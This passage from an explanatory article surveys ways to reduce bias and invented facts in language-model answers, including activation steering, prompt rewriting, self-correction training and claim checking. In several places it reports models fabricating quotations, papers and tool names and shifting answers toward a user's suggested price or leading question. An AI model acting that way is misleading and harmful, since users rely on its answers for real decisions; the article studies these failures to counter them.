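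MoLaCE ("mixture of latent concept experts") changes the model's activations instead of its prompt:

1. The researchers take pairs of prompts that differ only in stance, such as asking for evidence that supports a claim and evidence that challenges it. The average difference in activations gives a direction, as in Cox and colleagues' steering experiments.
2. They run versions of the model with that direction added at strengths from −3 to 3.
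3. They give each version a weight *w*, which depends on how closely the prompt aligns with the direction.
4. They mix the versions' predictions for every token:

P(next token) = sum over all strengths α of w(α) × P_α(next token)

The method needs several strengths because no single one suits every question. In one test on Llama, each fixed strength gave the right answer only 17–38% of the time, but for about 70% of questions, at least one strength gave the right answer. Giving all the versions equal weight also worked badly.

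MoLaCE improved eight of the nine results, but Llama's score on MMLU fell from 59.0% to 49.9%. Llama's accuracy on each wording of those questions rose, so it was right more often but less consistently. The method also requires access to a model's activations and extra computation for every token. Kim and Torr tested it on only three small models, and only with questions that have settled answers.

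### Removing the bias from the prompt

Before answering, a model can also try to rewrite the prompt to remove anything that could bias its decision. Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced this method, called *selfhelp*, in *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*, along with BiasBuster, a set of 13,465 test prompts built around college admissions. They reported that *selfhelp* reduced biased answers without anyone having to write examples for each bias.

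Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, later tested selfhelp on questions about finance, medicine and law. They added sentences that favoured the wrong answer, such as a claim that most people chose it or a warning that choosing the right answer would be severely punished if it proved wrong. The table shows accuracy with the misleading prompt and after selfhelp, averaged over three kinds of misleading sentence and a version with all three.

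| Model | Finance | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.5% → 92.5% | 32.3% → 86.8% | 50.0% → 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83.5% → 81.2% | 50.1% → 88.1% | 38.9% → 77.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 49.4% → 62.0% | 26.9% → 65.1% | 55.8% → 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% → 79.0% | 54.0% → 52.7% | 39.7% → 69.2% |

Selfhelp worked consistently only for GPT-4o. Lyu and colleagues got better results by having the model mark the biased sentences, name the type of bias, rewrite those sentences and repeat until it found no more bias. This method raised every average to between 78% and 95%, but needed several extra calls to the model for each question. A simple warning about bias raised GPT-4o's averages by only 11 to 14 points. Debate lowered the average in nine of the twelve combinations of model and field.

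These tests favour deletion, because the added sentences always pointed to the wrong answer and removing them could only help. Real prompts often contain evidence that is biased but useful. If a model deletes the €30,000 asking price, it also loses the information about the oven that the price provides. None of the three biases tested was anchoring. Prompts aimed at anchoring and confirmation bias, such as Anti-DP and Think-in-Opposites, have helped only with some questions or some models.

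### Training a model to correct itself

In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve a problem, judge the solution and try again only if they judged it wrong. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on examples built from its own right and wrong solutions, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct solutions and correct judgments.

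This self-correction training mostly improved the models' first attempts. On 500 mathematics problems, it raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 65.8% to 77.4%, but first attempts alone reached 77.0%, so second attempts added only 0.4 points. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 52.2% to 61.0%, with 59.0% on the first attempt. It tried again after 79 wrong answers and 29 right ones, correcting 18 of the wrong answers and making 8 of the right ones wrong.

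Without such training, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 52.2% to 39.4% in the same experiments when simply prompted to revise, and Llama-3.1-70B fell from 65.8% to 54.2%. When given information about which answers were wrong, they reached 57.0% and 72.2%. Unaided revision did improve two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by a few points.

Zhao and colleagues could reward the models automatically because each problem had a final answer that a program could check. There is no known correct value to check an estimate of a used oven's worth against. When facts are missing, Kalai and colleagues' proposal to penalise wrong answers more than "I don't know" might help instead.

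### Checking the details

None of these methods can supply a fact that the model doesn't have. *Retrieval* can, by searching for documents and adding them to the context before the model answers. It gives the model something to rely on but, as Roig found, doesn't always stop it from inventing more. Someone therefore has to check the answer against the documents, one claim at a time:

1. Split the draft into statements that could each be true or false.
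2. Find the passage that is supposed to support each statement.
3. Decide whether the passage supports the statement as worded.
4. Remove or label any statement that has no such passage.

A common shortcut is to check only that the source exists. That would have caught the fabricated court decisions in *Mata v. Avianca*. It would not have caught gpt-oss-120b's false quotation from the Intel manual or Claude 3.5 Haiku crediting Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper by other people, because both the manual and the paper are real. Even if the bakers' federation existed and had published a survey in 2021, the owner would still have to check that the 94% figure was in it.

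In Singh and Pawar's experiment on financial reports, the program that had the correct figures caught more planted errors than GPT-4o did without the filings, but in practice most of the work is finding those figures.

When a complete list of valid items exists, software can check a model's output against it. The program in *CCTU* has a list of every tool and parameter available for a task, so it can reject a call to one that a model has made up. The models corrected tool-call errors more often than most other violations. A programmer could also check package names against the official registry, which would catch names like dotenv-vault-lite unless somebody had published a package under that name.

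A second model can also check a draft, but if it reads the whole draft, it has both the false claim and the argument for it in its context. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest giving it each claim separately, since GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims that way. An open question is safer still because it doesn't presuppose the answer, though this is an inference from the experiments on loaded questions. For example, the checker could be asked "What share of these ovens still run after fifteen years, and who measured it?" without being told about the 94%.

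Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to have the model answer twice. If it invented a figure the first time, it may well invent a different one the second time, so disagreement between the answers is a warning. The method loses some right answers, and it misses any false claim that the model repeats consistently. A checker that can't look anything up can therefore detect uncertainty but can't establish that a claim is true.

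### What a user can do

Most users can choose which model to use and how to prompt it, but they can't retrain it or change its activations. The choice of model may matter more than the prompt. Knipper and colleagues found that a larger model reduced bias by up to 39.5%, while a more specific prompt reduced it by up to 14.9%.

The most direct advice is to withhold your preferred answer until the model has given its own. The bakery owner could ask what a used deck oven of this type and age sells for, without mentioning the €30,000 or calling the make reliable. In experiments, suggested prices and leading questions often change a model's answer. On TruthfulQA, for example, one of Kim and Torr's leading wordings cut Mistral's accuracy from 64.2% to 52.1%. But these experiments didn't test users who first held back an opinion and then revealed it, so the full advice is an inference from their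 results.

How the owner reveals the asking price afterwards also matters. In Cohen and Hage-Youssef's experiment, asking Claude "Are you sure?" made it far more likely to adopt a suggested price. The owner could instead write down the model's first estimate, start a new conversation, and give the asking price as one piece of evidence alongside recent sales. This would avoid challenging the model and hide its first answer from it, but this exact sequence is also untested.

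Another option is to ask the model for objections by following its answer with "Could you be wrong?", as Hills (2025) recommends in the paper of that name. Psychologists developed various forms of this question to help people reconsider their judgments. Hills tried it on ChatGPT-4o in July 2025. The model first described the "too much choice" effect, in which people given more options choose less often or are less satisfied, without mentioning that a large meta-analysis had found an average effect close to zero. After the question, it raised the controversy. In another example, it answered a medical question about a made-up disease as if the disease were real, then said when challenged that the disease appeared to be fictional.

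Hills repeated each example more than ten times with similar results, but he didn't measure accuracy or try the question on correct answers. If a model always replies "Yes, I could be wrong", its reply doesn't show whether the answer is wrong. The question is useful for getting a list of points, which the owner should check before accepting a new price.

Good advice from a model also has to change what the user does. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 3,793 adults in the UK and the US made decisions in four scenarios that tested anchoring, the sunk-cost effect and two other biases. One group had no AI advice, one could click to see it, one saw it automatically, and one saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. AI advice could reduce people's biases, but the effect depended on the design of the advice and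 on the bias being tested.
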